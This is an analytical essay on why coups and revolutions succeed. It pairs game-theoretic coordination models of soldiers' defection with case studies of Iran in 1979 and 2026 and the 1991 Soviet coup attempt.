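The game with two colonels has two stable outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over the other. Economists often address this with a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of how strong the regime is. This small amount of uncertainty can leave only one stable outcome.

Suppose a regime falls if at least a share s of its soldiers join a rebellion. A soldier who joins loses c whether or not the regime falls, and gains a prize worth 1 if it does. A soldier who stays out gets 0. Joining is therefore worthwhile if he thinks the probability of success is greater than c. Nobody knows s exactly, but each soldier has an estimate x, which equals s plus a random error. Soldiers have no other information about s, public or private.

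Soldiers who think the regime is weak will join and the rest will not. Call the highest estimate at which a soldier joins x\*, and call the strongest regime that still falls s\*. Then:

1. A soldier whose estimate is exactly x\* is undecided, so he must think that the regime will fall with probability c. It falls if s is no greater than s\*, which is true if his error is at least x\* − s\*. The probability of an error that large is therefore c.
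2. If the regime's strength is exactly s\*, just enough soldiers join to topple it, so the share joining is s\*. They are the soldiers whose errors are no greater than x\* − s\*. The probability of an error that small is therefore s\*.
3. Every error is either above or below x\* − s\*, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Hence c + s\* = 1, and **s\* = 1 − c**.

If c is 0.7, the regime falls only if toppling it takes less than 30% of the soldiers. If c is 0.4, the limit rises to 60%. A regime that takes half of the soldiers to topple therefore survives when c is 0.7 and falls when c is 0.4, even though it is equally strong in both cases.

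The share of soldiers who join depends on the size of the errors, although the dividing line does not. The formula therefore does not predict that a share of 1 − c will join. The table assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Share needed to topple the regime | Share joining if c = 0.7 | Share joining if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68%, and it falls | Nearly all, and it falls |
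| 50% | Less than 1%, and it survives | 90%, and it falls |
| 70% | Almost nobody, and it survives | 23%, and it survives |

In the middle row, 90% of the army joins the revolution, but 50% would have been enough to topple the regime. The rest join because they also expect it to fall. A historian who knew only that 90% had joined might wrongly infer that a regime can withstand the loss of most of its soldiers.

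The ratio c is a soldier's loss from joining a rebellion that fails, divided by the sum of that loss and his gain from joining one that succeeds. If the loss is 7 and the gain is 3, c is 0.7. Governments can raise c by punishing rebels more harshly, and plotters can lower it by promising promotions. The threshold therefore depends on payoffs and beliefs, and it can change overnight without any change in the number of soldiers or weapons.

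The result depends on leaving out public signals, which Singh considers the most important part of a coup. If soldiers trust a public announcement much more than their own estimates, the game can again have more than one stable outcome.

### Loyalists have to coordinate too

Soldiers who would like the government to survive also have to guess what others will do, because few of them want to be the last to defend it. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, add them to the global game as a second group. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and adherents choose whether to support the regime or desert it. The regime survives if

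**w + λE > R**

where R is the share of opponents who rebel, E is the share of adherents who support the regime, λ is the adherents' weight relative to the opponents, and w is the regime's structural strength, which does not depend on either group's choices.

Suppose w is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. If 80% of adherents support the regime, its total strength is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so 50% of the opponents must rebel to bring it down. If only 40% of adherents support it, its strength falls to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and 30% of the opponents are enough. The regime is much easier to topple even though no adherent has changed sides.

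Adherents are also more likely to desert if they expect a large rebellion, and opponents are more likely to rebel if they expect desertions. Harsher repression therefore deters opponents and also reassures adherents that few opponents will rebel. Rewarding adherents works similarly, so Tyson and Smith conclude that repression and rewards are substitutes.

The model includes a public signal, and the feedback between the groups further increases its influence. Regime insiders respond to bad news on the radio even when they have better private information, because they know that their less informed opponents will react to it. In the model, public information changes both groups' behaviour by the same amount. A ruler who privately assures his officers that all is well will therefore achieve little unless his opponents hear something similar.

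### When plotters choose to act

In all of these models, each person who joins adds to the rebellion's strength. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model of a coup, an actor's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing, so a large crowd is not equivalent to a small coup. This agrees with the reasons for counting only the relevant force, but it also implies that a headcount within that force would miss who has the weapons and who gives the orders.

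Capozza also has an unusual explanation for why about half of coups succeed. He assumes that plotters act as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of execution. If they would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they act when their chances reach 50%. The success rate then reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose, and we can learn little from it about the regimes they attack. This would explain why the rate has hardly changed while coup attempts have become much rarer.

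The same reasoning suggests another way to read the success rates that Albrecht and colleagues found. If every group of plotters judged its chances correctly and acted at the first worthwhile moment, then elite officers, who succeeded 76.4% of the time, acted as if they would lose about three times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, while other officers, at 29%, acted as if they had about two and a half times as much to gain as to lose. Generals have comfortable positions to lose, so they plausibly wait for better odds. If so, part of their higher success rate comes from patience, and the difference between the rates is weaker evidence about persuasion than Singh thinks. But plotters are often wrong about their chances, and we can't tell how often from the success rate alone.

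In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, so officers who have not yet taken sides have reason to act early instead of waiting to see who wins. A reputation for revenge can therefore help a coup, but if a junta is too frightening, nobody wants to join it.

He adds that terror protects a regime when it is selective and topples it when it is indiscriminate. The simpler global game shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a soldier loses 7 by joining a failed rebellion and gains 3 by joining a successful one. If the ruler starts to purge loyal soldiers too, and the soldier loses 5 even if he stays out, joining a failed rebellion leaves him only 2 worse off than obeying. His c falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the strongest regime that can fall is now one that falls only if 60% of its soldiers rebel, up from 30%.

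### Fitting the model to real coups

Work on global games has mostly been theoretical, but *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) estimated one from historical coups. It used records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, covering 10,764 country-years. Coup attempts took place in 839 country-years, and a coup succeeded in 376 of those (45%).

In the first stage of their model, a coup attempt occurs if the average benefit of a successful coup, b, is positive. In the second, people decide whether to join based on private estimates of the regime's strength. If the cost of failure is set at 1 and the estimates are very precise, the regime falls when the share needed to topple it is at most b/(1 + b). This is equivalent to the earlier result because c equals 1/(1 + b). For example, a benefit of 1.5 gives a c of 0.4 and a dividing line of 0.6.

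Baker and colleagues then estimated the values of benefit and strength that best fit the record. Coups were less attractive in countries that were richer, faster-growing or more democratic, or that had older regimes. When they simulated raising each country's democracy score by one standard deviation, the number of country-years with coups fell by about 7%.

The estimates of regime strength are harder to trust. In the preferred version, only population growth and a measure of coup-proofing predict it. Population growth has no obvious connection with resisting a coup. Coup-proofing, the arrangements rulers make to protect themselves from their armies, is associated with *weaker* regimes. Raising it by one standard deviation in the simulation produced about 15% more successful coups. Baker and colleagues suggest that threatened rulers adopt these arrangements because they are already vulnerable,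 so the result does not show that coup-proofing backfires.

A more elaborate version of the model also estimates how accurate people's private information is, which requires a measure of how many people joined each coup. The records do not contain one, so Baker and colleagues assumed at least 90% participation in coups described as popular and at most 10% in those described as conspiratorial.

| Type of coup | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
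|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial ("weak") | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| Popular ("strong") | 11 | 71 | 87% |

Coups with few participants can succeed, as the 500 rebels in Ghana and the 60 paratroopers in Dahomey show, even though the table's top row records 198 failures and no successes. Baker and colleagues warn that their categories do not measure participation directly, and such a one-sided record suggests that the label partly reflects the outcome. People may call a plot a conspiracy if the police uncovered it but a coup if it succeeded, so the table is weak evidence that a coup needs mass support.

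Better information hardly changed the number of successful coups in the simulations. It reduced the number of popular coups that failed from three to about one, but these numbers are very small and the estimate is uncertain.

A deeper problem is that Baker and colleagues assume a regime's strength does not affect whether anyone tries to overthrow it. Capozza's plotters wait until their chances are good enough. If he is right, strong regimes mostly face coups in their weak moments, so the attempts that Baker and colleagues used to estimate strength are a misleading sample.

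### Can any of this predict a coup?

These theories make some predictions that could have turned out false. Singh's implies that plotters will head for broadcasting stations, that most coups will involve little killing, and that confused messages will hurt popular rebels' chances. He commented on Guaidó's tweet on the day of the uprising, before its failure was certain. But predicting the winner requires knowing what officers expect of one another, which researchers usually learn from interviews after the event. By then, Singh's theory can explain almost any result, because researchers can always say that the winner managed expectations better.

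The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh to explain. The rebels took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a major newspaper, but still lost. Orbach thinks a modern country has too many channels for one broadcast to decide the outcome. Each side has to compete to make its version of events believable, which makes a coup more like an election campaign than Singh allows.

Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to the predictions of global games, and others in which simpler rules of thumb fitted people's choices better. Soldiers are unlikely to calculate more carefully than the volunteers in these experiments, although they have much stronger reasons to try.

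Forecasters can estimate the general risk of a coup better than its timing. LSE's *What Predicts a Coup*, a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic changes were more reliable warnings than long-run conditions alone, but that the exact timing could not be predicted. Luttwak thought coups were hard to fit into any orderly theory because they depend on the ambitions of a few well-placed people. Anderson, who quotes him, argues that models of coordination must be combined with knowledge of the particular society. Officers' expectations of each other will differ between a country with frequent bloodless coups and Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with a long constitutional tradition.

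Granovetter and Kuran help explain why timing is so hard to predict. If one person's threshold can make the difference between a riot of 100 and a riot of one, and people hide their thresholds, even an excellent model would often be wrong.

### When force still decides

In the model of Baker and colleagues, expectations matter only for regimes of intermediate strength, because the weakest fall even if nobody joins the rebels and the strongest survive even if everyone does. For the regimes in between, the coordination theory assumes that officers care more about avoiding a fight with fellow soldiers than about who governs. Sutton points out that Singh's whole argument depends on this assumption.

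Some soldiers do not meet this condition. Suppose Colonel B commands the presidential guard and expects the plotters to execute him if they win. His value for joint support of the coup falls from 2 to −5, while the other numbers stay the same. He will now back the government whatever A does, because if A backs the coup, B gets 0 by fighting and −5 by joining. Colonel A knows this. He would get 0 by fighting B and 2 by supporting the government, so he supports the government, even though he would have liked the coup to succeed. Joint support for the coup is therefore no longer a stable outcome. Niger's presidential guard may have had a similar effect in August 2026, when the other army units that the mutineers were counting on never joined them.

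Plotters can also use force to change expectations. They need armed men to seize a radio station, and an announcement of victory is much more believable if the president is in custody. Matthews finds that coups succeed more often when plotters capture the leader. This fits both explanations, since a captured president can't command his guard or tell the rest of the army that he is still in charge.

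## How much of the Iranian state had stopped obeying by February 1979?

In 1978 the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had 413,000 men in his armed forces: 285,000 soldiers, 100,000 airmen and 28,000 sailors. Eisenstadt's *Iran's Islamic Revolution* (2011) describes these forces as the most modern in the region after Israel's. The size of the police is less clear. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, quoted in Understanding Society's *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014), put the army and police together at over 300,000, probably leaving out the air force and navy. Unless otherwise stated, the shares below are of the 413,000 and would be smaller if the police were included.

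On 11 February 1979 these forces stopped defending the government. Skocpol found this hard to fit into her theory of revolutions because no foreign army had defeated them.

The Shah had organised his forces so that they could hardly act without him, because his father had come to power through a coup and he feared another. He made the heads of the services report to him separately, forbade them to meet and plan together, and personally approved every troop movement and military flight. According to Iran Prism's *48 Hours*, an anonymous account that draws on memoirs and histories, the American general Robert Huyser tried to get the five most senior commanders to work together in January 1979 and found that some had never met.

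### The strikes

The protests began in January 1978, after a government newspaper defamed Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric who had led the religious opposition since 1963. Police killed six demonstrators in the city of Qom. For months afterwards, crowds gathered to mourn the dead, troops fired on them, and the new deaths led to more demonstrations.

Workers at the Tehran oil refinery struck in September, and those at Abadan followed in October. By the end of that month, 67,000 skilled oil workers had walked out, according to Iran Prism. The historian Peyman Jafari, in Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, puts the oil industry's share of Iran's 3.54 million workers at about 2.3%, or some 81,000 people, so the strikers were about 2% of the country's workers. The strike cut oil production by 95%, from 5.3 million barrels a day to about 250,000 by late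 December, less than half of what Iran consumed.

Civil servants, bank staff and customs officers also went on strike. Their numbers are much less certain than those of the oil strikers, but Curtis's *Iran Country Study* describes the strikes as "virtually shutting down the government".

Most of these people stayed home or sat idle at their desks, but the oil workers, though unarmed, changed sides. At the end of December their coordinating committee took over production. Jafari argues in *Centrality of class independence* that Khomeini's revolutionary council could not have acted as a rival government without this takeover.

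### Deserters and mutineers

Eisenstadt takes the best-known figures on desertion from the military historian Steven Ward. Between 100 and 200 men were absent from the armed forces each day at the start of 1978, and more than 1,000 by the end of the year.

These figures can be read in two ways. If about 1,000 men were missing on a typical day, they made up 0.24% of the armed forces, and the loss hardly mattered. If another 1,000 men left for good each day, about 42,000 would have gone between 1 January and 11 February, or about 10%. Even then, the Shah's generals would still have had more than 350,000 men.

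An Iraqi assessment from July 1980, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, put navy desertions at 3,000 to 4,000 out of more than 28,000, or 11–14%. But it counted men who left after the Shah's fall, so it can't be used to explain why he fell.

The opposition made desertion easier. Demonstrators handed flowers to soldiers, and young conscripts who wanted to leave could get civilian clothes and the fare home. Soldiers who fired on crowds heard that the revolutionaries would eventually punish them.

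On 11 December 1978, conscripts at the Lavizan barracks in Tehran shot and killed more than a dozen of their officers and wounded many others. Even if a hundred men had taken part, they would have been 0.02% of the armed forces. But the attack inspired mutinies elsewhere, and commanders responded by confining many units to barracks. This took far more soldiers off the streets than the mutineers could have removed on their own, and most of those soldiers had not disobeyed any orders.

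### The Shah leaves

At the end of December, Shahpour Bakhtiar, a moderate opponent of the Shah, agreed to form a government if the Shah left the country. Bakhtiar wanted to prosecute soldiers and policemen who had shot protesters, which gave the security forces little reason to fight for him. General Oveissi, the hardline army commander, resigned on 4 January, and the Shah flew to Egypt on the 16th.

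The Shah's departure removed the one person on whom every important order had depended. The generals could not agree on whether to support Bakhtiar, go over to Khomeini or seize power themselves. *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty* also dates the military's failure to these weeks, since the military had carried out its duties under the Shah's direct orders until then. Some police began to keep order alongside the protesters, according to Middle East Forum's *Why Iran Is Not Repeating 1979*. When Khomeini returned on 1 February to a crowd that Eisenstadt puts at more than 3 million, the military did not try to stop him.

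### Three days in February

The air force relied on technicians called *homafaran*, whose specialised skills made them important in the way Luttwak thought pilots were to an airborne brigade. Many were angry because the air force had extended their contracts against their will, keeping them from better-paid civilian jobs.

Iran Prism gives the most detailed figures for what followed, but it is anonymous, so its figures are less reliable than Eisenstadt's. On the evening of 9 February, air force cadets in Tehran cheered a broadcast of Khomeini's speeches, and a quarrel with pro-Shah officers became a gunfight. Between 50 and 200 men of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's elite troops, attacked technicians at the Doshan Tappeh air base. The technicians opened the arsenal and handed out about 2,000 rifles. Thousands of civilians broke the curfew to help them, guerrilla groups joined in, and by the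 next afternoon the rebels had taken seven police stations.

The Guard had about 18,000 men, or 4% of the armed forces. One of its brigades tried to retake the streets with about 30 tanks, fewer than 2% of Iran's 1,870, but huge crowds blocked them. General Badrei, who commanded the ground forces, planned a coup, but a major on his staff leaked the plan.

On the morning of 11 February, the chief of staff, General Gharabaghi, and 22 other senior officers signed a declaration of neutrality. They also promised to support the people's demands, so the declaration was not entirely neutral, but in practice they ordered the troops to stand aside and return to base.

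| Step | People involved | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil strikes | 67,000–81,000 | About 2% of Iran's workers | Stood aside, then changed sides |
| Strikes in ministries, banks and customs | Unknown | Large enough to nearly halt the government | Stood aside |
| Absences by late 1978 | More than 1,000 a day | 0.24%, or up to about 10% by February | Deserted |
| Lavizan shootings | Unknown, but few | Probably under 0.1% | Mutinied |
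| Technicians' revolt | Unknown; 5,000 would be 5% of the air force | 1.2% if 5,000 | Changed sides |
| Declaration of neutrality | 23 signatories | Under 0.01%, but binding on everyone else | Stood aside |

The military rows add up to a rough upper estimate of 11–12% of personnel who had deserted, mutinied or changed sides by the morning of 11 February. A much larger share were already doing nothing, because they were in barracks or had no orders. This group mattered most, but nobody seems to have counted it.

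### Could the army have held on?

If the generals had refused to sign the declaration, they would still have had most of their men and nearly all their tanks, and the Guard had nine men for each of the 2,000 rifles taken from the arsenal. But the rebels were also looting other armouries, the coup plan had leaked, and the generals could cross Tehran safely only by helicopter. They could perhaps have prolonged the fighting for days or weeks, with many more deaths. It is hard to see how they would have restored Bakhtiar's authority, since his government had little control over its own ministries. The declaration probably affected when the government fell and how many people died more than whether it fell.

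The technicians' revolt looks similar. Without it, the opposition would have had fewer weapons in February, and Bakhtiar might have lasted long enough to negotiate. But Khomeini had already appointed his own prime minister on 5 February, and the oil committee supported him.

The army could not easily have replaced the oil workers. It had enough soldiers to put four beside each of the 67,000 strikers, but ordinary soldiers can't run a refinery, and the armed forces' technical specialists were among their most disaffected members. Soldiers might have forced some strikers back to work, but forced workers can shirk, and just a few of them can stop a complicated plant.

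Huyser, whom Washington had sent to hold the military together, later said the army had "everything we needed, except fuel". According to Iran Prism, oil workers refused to let deliveries through to the army, and when the United States chartered a tanker, the workers demanded its cargo as a gift to the people. Huyser had reason to blame the fuel shortage rather than his own mission, and the Guard evidently found fuel for its tanks in February. Still, the shortage would have worsened the longer the army fought.

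The strikes were therefore the most likely decisive cause, because even a loyal army would have had to deal with them. But they were not enough on their own. Oil output had almost reached its lowest point in December, and the government survived another six weeks, until soldiers with access to an arsenal also rebelled.

### A rotten army or an unstoppable crowd?

Historians disagree about whether the state decayed from within or the protesters overwhelmed it. The sociologist Said Amir Arjomand stressed that the state was weak because it was built around the Shah, and that it collapsed when he lost the will to rule.

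The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues that Iranians joined the protests because they saw the opposition growing, not because they saw the state weakening. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, notes that Khomeini's delegates in Tehran kept no minutes or recordings until they had won, because they still feared what the state could do. Mehdi Bazargan, later Khomeini's prime minister, visited him outside Paris in October 1978 and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of elections. Bazargan thought the United States would never allow a revolution.

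Kurzman's interviews also suggest that the crowds kept growing because people joined once enough others were protesting, as models of personal thresholds predict. If people had cared only about the result, they would have stayed at home at that point. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said that he spoke up when he was "certain that the people were not for the shah".

The order of events in 1978 supports Kurzman's explanation. The large demonstrations came first, then the strikes, and the first major mutiny came only in December, during some of the largest marches of the year. Ward's figures also show absences rising over the year, which suggests the protests were wearing the army down. Arjomand's explanation fits January and February 1979 better. The generals had hundreds of thousands of men but failed to agree on any plan, which the Shah's way of commanding them can explain and the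 crowds can't.

Kurzman was more sceptical. Iranians told him that they had not known from one day to the next what they would do. An explanation implies that someone with the right information could have expected the outcome, and he doubted this was possible when people were so confused. If he is right, a share calculated afterwards may be accurate but would have been useless as a warning.

### Washington and the Shah's restraint

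The Shah owed his throne partly to foreigners. Britain and the Soviet Union had put him on it in 1941, and Britain and the United States had backed the coup that kept him there in 1953. When the Carter administration criticised his record on human rights, he took this as proof that the administration was plotting with his opponents, even though it had repeatedly declared its support for him.

Huyser's mission made the confusion worse. He was supposed to reassure the generals, persuade them to support Bakhtiar and discourage a coup. Ward found that the generals expected Huyser to tell them what to do, the Shah thought Huyser was arranging a deal to end the monarchy, and the revolutionaries thought he had come to organise a coup. *Policy Perception and Misperception* identifies failed policy, more than failed intelligence, as the main American contribution to the Shah's fall. The strikes and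 marches would have happened even without these American mistakes.

The Shah was also reluctant to order a massacre. Religion Unplugged's *Iranians Rebelled In 1979* recounts that he told the American ambassador he would not "murder the youth of my nation" to rule it. His troops had nevertheless killed many people. On 8 September 1978 they fired on a crowd in Tehran, and estimates of the dead range from 88, in a later study of official records, to the opposition's claim of more than 4,000. Soldiers had no training in crowd control, so they often had to choose between shooting and doing nothing.

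More killing might have saved the Shah, but it would also have tested the conscripts' obedience much more severely. Eisenstadt compares Iran with the Syrian city of Hama, where the army crushed an uprising in 1982 and killed 15,000 to 30,000 people. Syria could seal off a single city, impose a news blackout and send in units from the ruling minority. The Shah faced protests across the country, and much of his army came from the same families as the protesters.

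### The same country in 2026

Khomeini's government rebuilt the security forces with the Shah's fall in mind. It kept the army but purged it, and created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as a rival force in May 1979. In 1980 it added the Basij, a militia that now answers to the Guards. Leaders could then choose which force to send against a crowd. When army and Guards units near Qazvin refused to put down riots in August 1994, the government flew in special units from elsewhere. The Shah's commanders had responded to mutinies by keeping soldiers they distrusted in barracks, but they had few reliable troops to replace them.

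The new system faced its hardest test in protests over inflation and the falling currency that began on 28 December 2025. *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) counted 574 protest sites in 185 cities by 12 January. The government crushed the protests with far more violence than the Shah had used. State media reported at least 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Iran Protests Have Taken Thousands of Lives*. Religion Unplugged cites an estimate of 30,000 or more deaths in two days.

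*Is the Iranian Regime Finally Falling?* (haifadiarist, 2026) cites a report by Israel's Channel 12, attributed to Western intelligence, that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had left the Guards and the Basij. Nobody has confirmed this, and Israel had an interest in encouraging defections. Even 900 defectors would equal 1% of the Basij's 90,000 regular members. The SAIS Observer's *Why the Iranian Protests Didn’t Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026) also reported signs of defection in the police, but noted that the opposition had no public plan for protecting soldiers who changed sides.

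Most analysts saw little sign of a split. Nakhoul (2026), reporting for Reuters in mid-January, found no fracture in the security elite. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found few credible signs of high-level defections and little evidence that the authorities had needed to rely heavily on the Guards' special units. The second finding is useful because refusals are easier to hide than the emergency deployments they would require.

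Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) reports isolated refusals to fire in the regular army, which seemed the most likely force to break because it had many conscripts. But the government mostly used other forces against the crowds and sent the army to secure certain locations. The article also cites a study of more than 36,000 days of protest worldwide, which found that conscript armies were no less likely than volunteer armies to respond with violence.

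The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within hours. Eighteen days later the Revolutionary Guards were still fighting, which *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?* (Farhadi, 2026) attributes to their flexible command structure. The Shah's army, by contrast, stopped functioning within weeks of his leaving Iran in 1979. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers under foreign attack have other reasons to keep fighting, but it fits the view that the Shah's personal control had made his forces fragile.

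The opposition had changed as well as the security forces. MERIP's *Rethinking Political Change in Iran from Protest to War* (2026) points out that workers, teachers and pensioners did not join the 2026 uprising as organised groups, although oil contract workers had struck in sympathy with protesters in 2022. The government therefore still had fuel and working offices while it fought the crowds. We can't tell from this case whether the Guards would have held together through months of strikes like those of 1978.

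Loyalty to the system also doesn't guarantee obedience to its leader. In November 2026, hardline supporters of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, rallied outside the Guards' headquarters and accused the military of ignoring his orders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Демонстрация женщин в Тегеране* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that the military disobeyed him, but the Guards had come out of the war stronger, and a ruler may struggle to command a force strong enough to protect him from everyone else.

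## Who had to change sides for the Soviet Union to fall?

The men who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union on 19 August 1991 already commanded nearly all of its armed personnel. Their eight-member committee included defence minister Dmitry Yazov, interior minister Boris Pugo, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, who headed the KGB, the state security service. They gave up within three days. The Soviet Union broke up in December, and hardly any soldiers fought for or against it. Defections in the two events need to be counted separately, because the coup's outcome depended on a few commanders over three days, whereas thousands of officials brought about the break-up over more than a year.

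### Six tanks without ammunition

The plotters wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics. They confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea, but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest republic. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building in Moscow, known as the White House, and urged Russians to resist.

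Estimates of the force the plotters sent into Moscow vary widely. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Ally Saw 'Swan Lake' as Call to Arms* gives more than 4,000 troops and 360 tanks. Pavel Felgenhauer, a military correspondent who spent part of the coup inside the White House, estimated in The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* that the force had fewer than 10,000 army troops, or up to 20,000 men with airborne, interior ministry and KGB units included, and more than 100 tanks. Ruslan Khasbulatov, a leader of the Russian parliament, told deputies on 21 August that they had faced more than 500 tanks, according to the National Security Archive's *Emergency Session of the Supreme Soviet of the RSFSR* (1991). He was praising their resistance, so he had reason to choose a high figure.

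An archived encyclopedia entry, *Soviet Army*, lists 3,668,075 active personnel in 1991, without giving a source, and about 54,400 tanks. Even 500 tanks would have been less than 1% of the army's tanks.

The clearest defection was Major Sergei Yevdokimov's. Yeltsin's supporters persuaded him to move six tanks up to the White House. The tanks had no ammunition. With full crews of three, they carried 18 men.

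| Group | People | Share of 20,000 in Moscow | Share of the Soviet army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops sent to Moscow, highest estimate | 20,000 | 100% | 0.55% |
| Troops sent to Moscow, lowest estimate | 4,000 | – | 0.11% |
| Alpha, a KGB special unit that did not attack | About 500 | 2.5% | 0.014% |
| Crews of the six tanks | About 18 | 0.09% | 0.0005% |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because KGB and interior ministry troops did not belong to the army.

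A battalion of paratroopers is harder to classify, because the crowd welcomed it but it may have been part of the assault force. General Alexander Lebed brought it to the White House on the evening of 19 August with up to 20 armoured vehicles. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that its soldiers said they had come "for the people's sake". The eyewitness in Brookings' *A front row seat for the Russian coup of '91* remembers people putting flowers into the gun barrels of troops arriving from Tula, and thinking that the coup had failed. But Lebed had announced that his orders were to "secure" the building. According to Felgenhauer, documents that surfaced later show that the paratroopers were supposed to clear a path through the crowd for Alpha. Yazov also said afterwards that the head of the airborne troops, Pavel Grachev, had asked his permission to send them.

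The battalion left the next morning. If it had 400 men and all of them had changed sides, defectors would have made up only about 2% of the 20,000.

Andrei Dunayev also sent 1,000 armed police cadets to defend Yeltsin's headquarters, according to Euronews' *30 years since the failed August coup* (2021). Dunayev was Russia's own deputy interior minister, so the cadets were obeying their usual superiors. Almost 19,000 of the 20,000 troops would have had to stand aside for the cadets and tank crews to outnumber those still loyal to the plotters. No account suggests that so many had decided to.

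### Why the plotters never attacked

*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Brusstar and Jones, 1995) found no evidence that any general refused Yazov's orders to deploy. Senior commanders met on 20 August to plan an attack on Moscow's White House, and none of them refused either. Grachev later testified that he had thought it a "dubious idea" but did not say so. That night one of Yazov's deputies reported on the size of the crowd around the building, and Yazov ordered the troops to halt. Brusstar and Jones conclude that he did so because he feared heavy bloodshed and perhaps civil war, and that defections had little influence on his decision.

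In his chapter on the coup, Naunihal Singh gives more weight to beliefs about who was winning. According to Orbach's summary, the plotters had far more force, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the coup leaders were feeble old men whose soldiers were abandoning them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack.

Yeltsin's supporters tried to create this impression. After the six tanks moved, officers in the White House telephoned their friends in the army to say that "part of the Tamanskaya division has turned coat". Felgenhauer says the calls caused panic in the Defence Ministry. Sergei Filatov, a member of the Russian parliament, had leaflets produced on every printer and copier in the building, and other members visited military units. On 21 August, two days after the six tanks moved, Yeltsin told parliament that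 two whole divisions, the Taman and the Kantemirov, had come over to Russia.

The plotters controlled state television but used it badly. It showed the ballet *Swan Lake* between their announcements. At five o'clock on the first afternoon, they held a press conference that Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* calls a disaster. They seemed nervous and half apologetic, reporters openly accused them of staging a coup, and Vice President Gennady Yanayev's hands shook. Broadcasting the press conference made the plotters' weakness common knowledge among their own officers, and that evening the news included Yeltsin speaking from the top of a tank.

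It is hard to tell whether the plotters feared disobedience or bloodshed more. Some soldiers would probably have obeyed an order to attack. On the night of 20 August, armoured vehicles drove at barricades near the White House, and three civilians died. One deputy told parliament that an officer had shown him live bullets and said he would follow orders.

But the attack also needed Alpha, which was to fight its way through the building room by room. Its commander, Viktor Karpukhin, had gone to look at the crowd and then warned a KGB superior that the operation would end in a bloodbath. Alpha's 500 men were as hard to replace as the pilots in Luttwak's example of the distant brigade. Accounts differ on whether Alpha refused to attack or the plotters cancelled the assault first. Yeltsin told parliament that Kryuchkov had called it off at about three in the morning.

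The two fears may have been much the same. Felgenhauer thought a massacre could have set off a mass rebellion beyond the army's control. The people outside the White House could not have stopped a determined attack, but they could make it bloody enough that officers would doubt one another's willingness to carry it out. Singh argues that civilians seldom affect a coup unless they influence officers, as this crowd did.

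The plotters' forces were also badly prepared. China had sent more than 100,000 soldiers into Beijing in 1989, at least five times as many as entered Moscow. The Moscow police stayed neutral, and nobody enforced the curfew. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, whose superior had sent him to help impose martial law, told Felgenhauer that when he saw the available forces, he told his colleagues he was going home for a nap and advised them to do the same.

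### Commanders on both sides

Grachev attended two planning sessions with KGB officials before the coup, on 5 and 16 August. During the coup, he helped to plan the assault while promising Yeltsin's side that he would not carry it out, so on 20 August both the plotters and Yeltsin could have counted him as on their side. He later became Russia's defence minister, an example of what MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes call "a payoff, if you guess right".

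Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, became Soviet defence minister within days of the coup. He said he had been ready to attack the Kremlin from the air if Yazov ordered an assault on the White House. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Russian Bonparte* (1993) reports that Mikhail Moiseev, a former chief of the general staff, said Shaposhnikov and Grachev had supplied the aircraft and paratroopers for the plotters' build-up around Moscow. Both men had reason to slant their accounts, since Shaposhnikov had become minister and Moiseev had lost his job. In Leningrad, the regional commander, Viktor Samsonov, announced the state of emergency on television but declared himself neutral once the coup was failing.

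Some senior officers backed the plotters wholeheartedly. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991) cites a coded message, reportedly from the commander of the Volga-Ural district, that demanded tougher action against Yeltsin.

Officers had also learned that politicians might blame them for civilian deaths. In 1989 troops broke up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi, Georgia, and their commander became the scapegoat. Lebed, who was there, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) that from 1988 his orders to act against civilians came only by telephone, and that Gorbachev then behaved as if he knew nothing about them. This gave officers without written orders a good reason to wait for somebody else to shoot first.

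### A run on the state

In the four months after the coup, officials mattered more than soldiers. Steven Solnick, in *Stealing the State*, compares the Soviet collapse to a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound may rush to withdraw her money if she expects others to, because latecomers may get nothing.

Soviet officials managed factories, buildings and bank accounts that belonged to the state. According to Solnick, superiors had only weak control over these officials even before Gorbachev. When Gorbachev's reforms began, officials used their freedom to take the assets for themselves. Each official who got away with it gave the others more reason to do the same.

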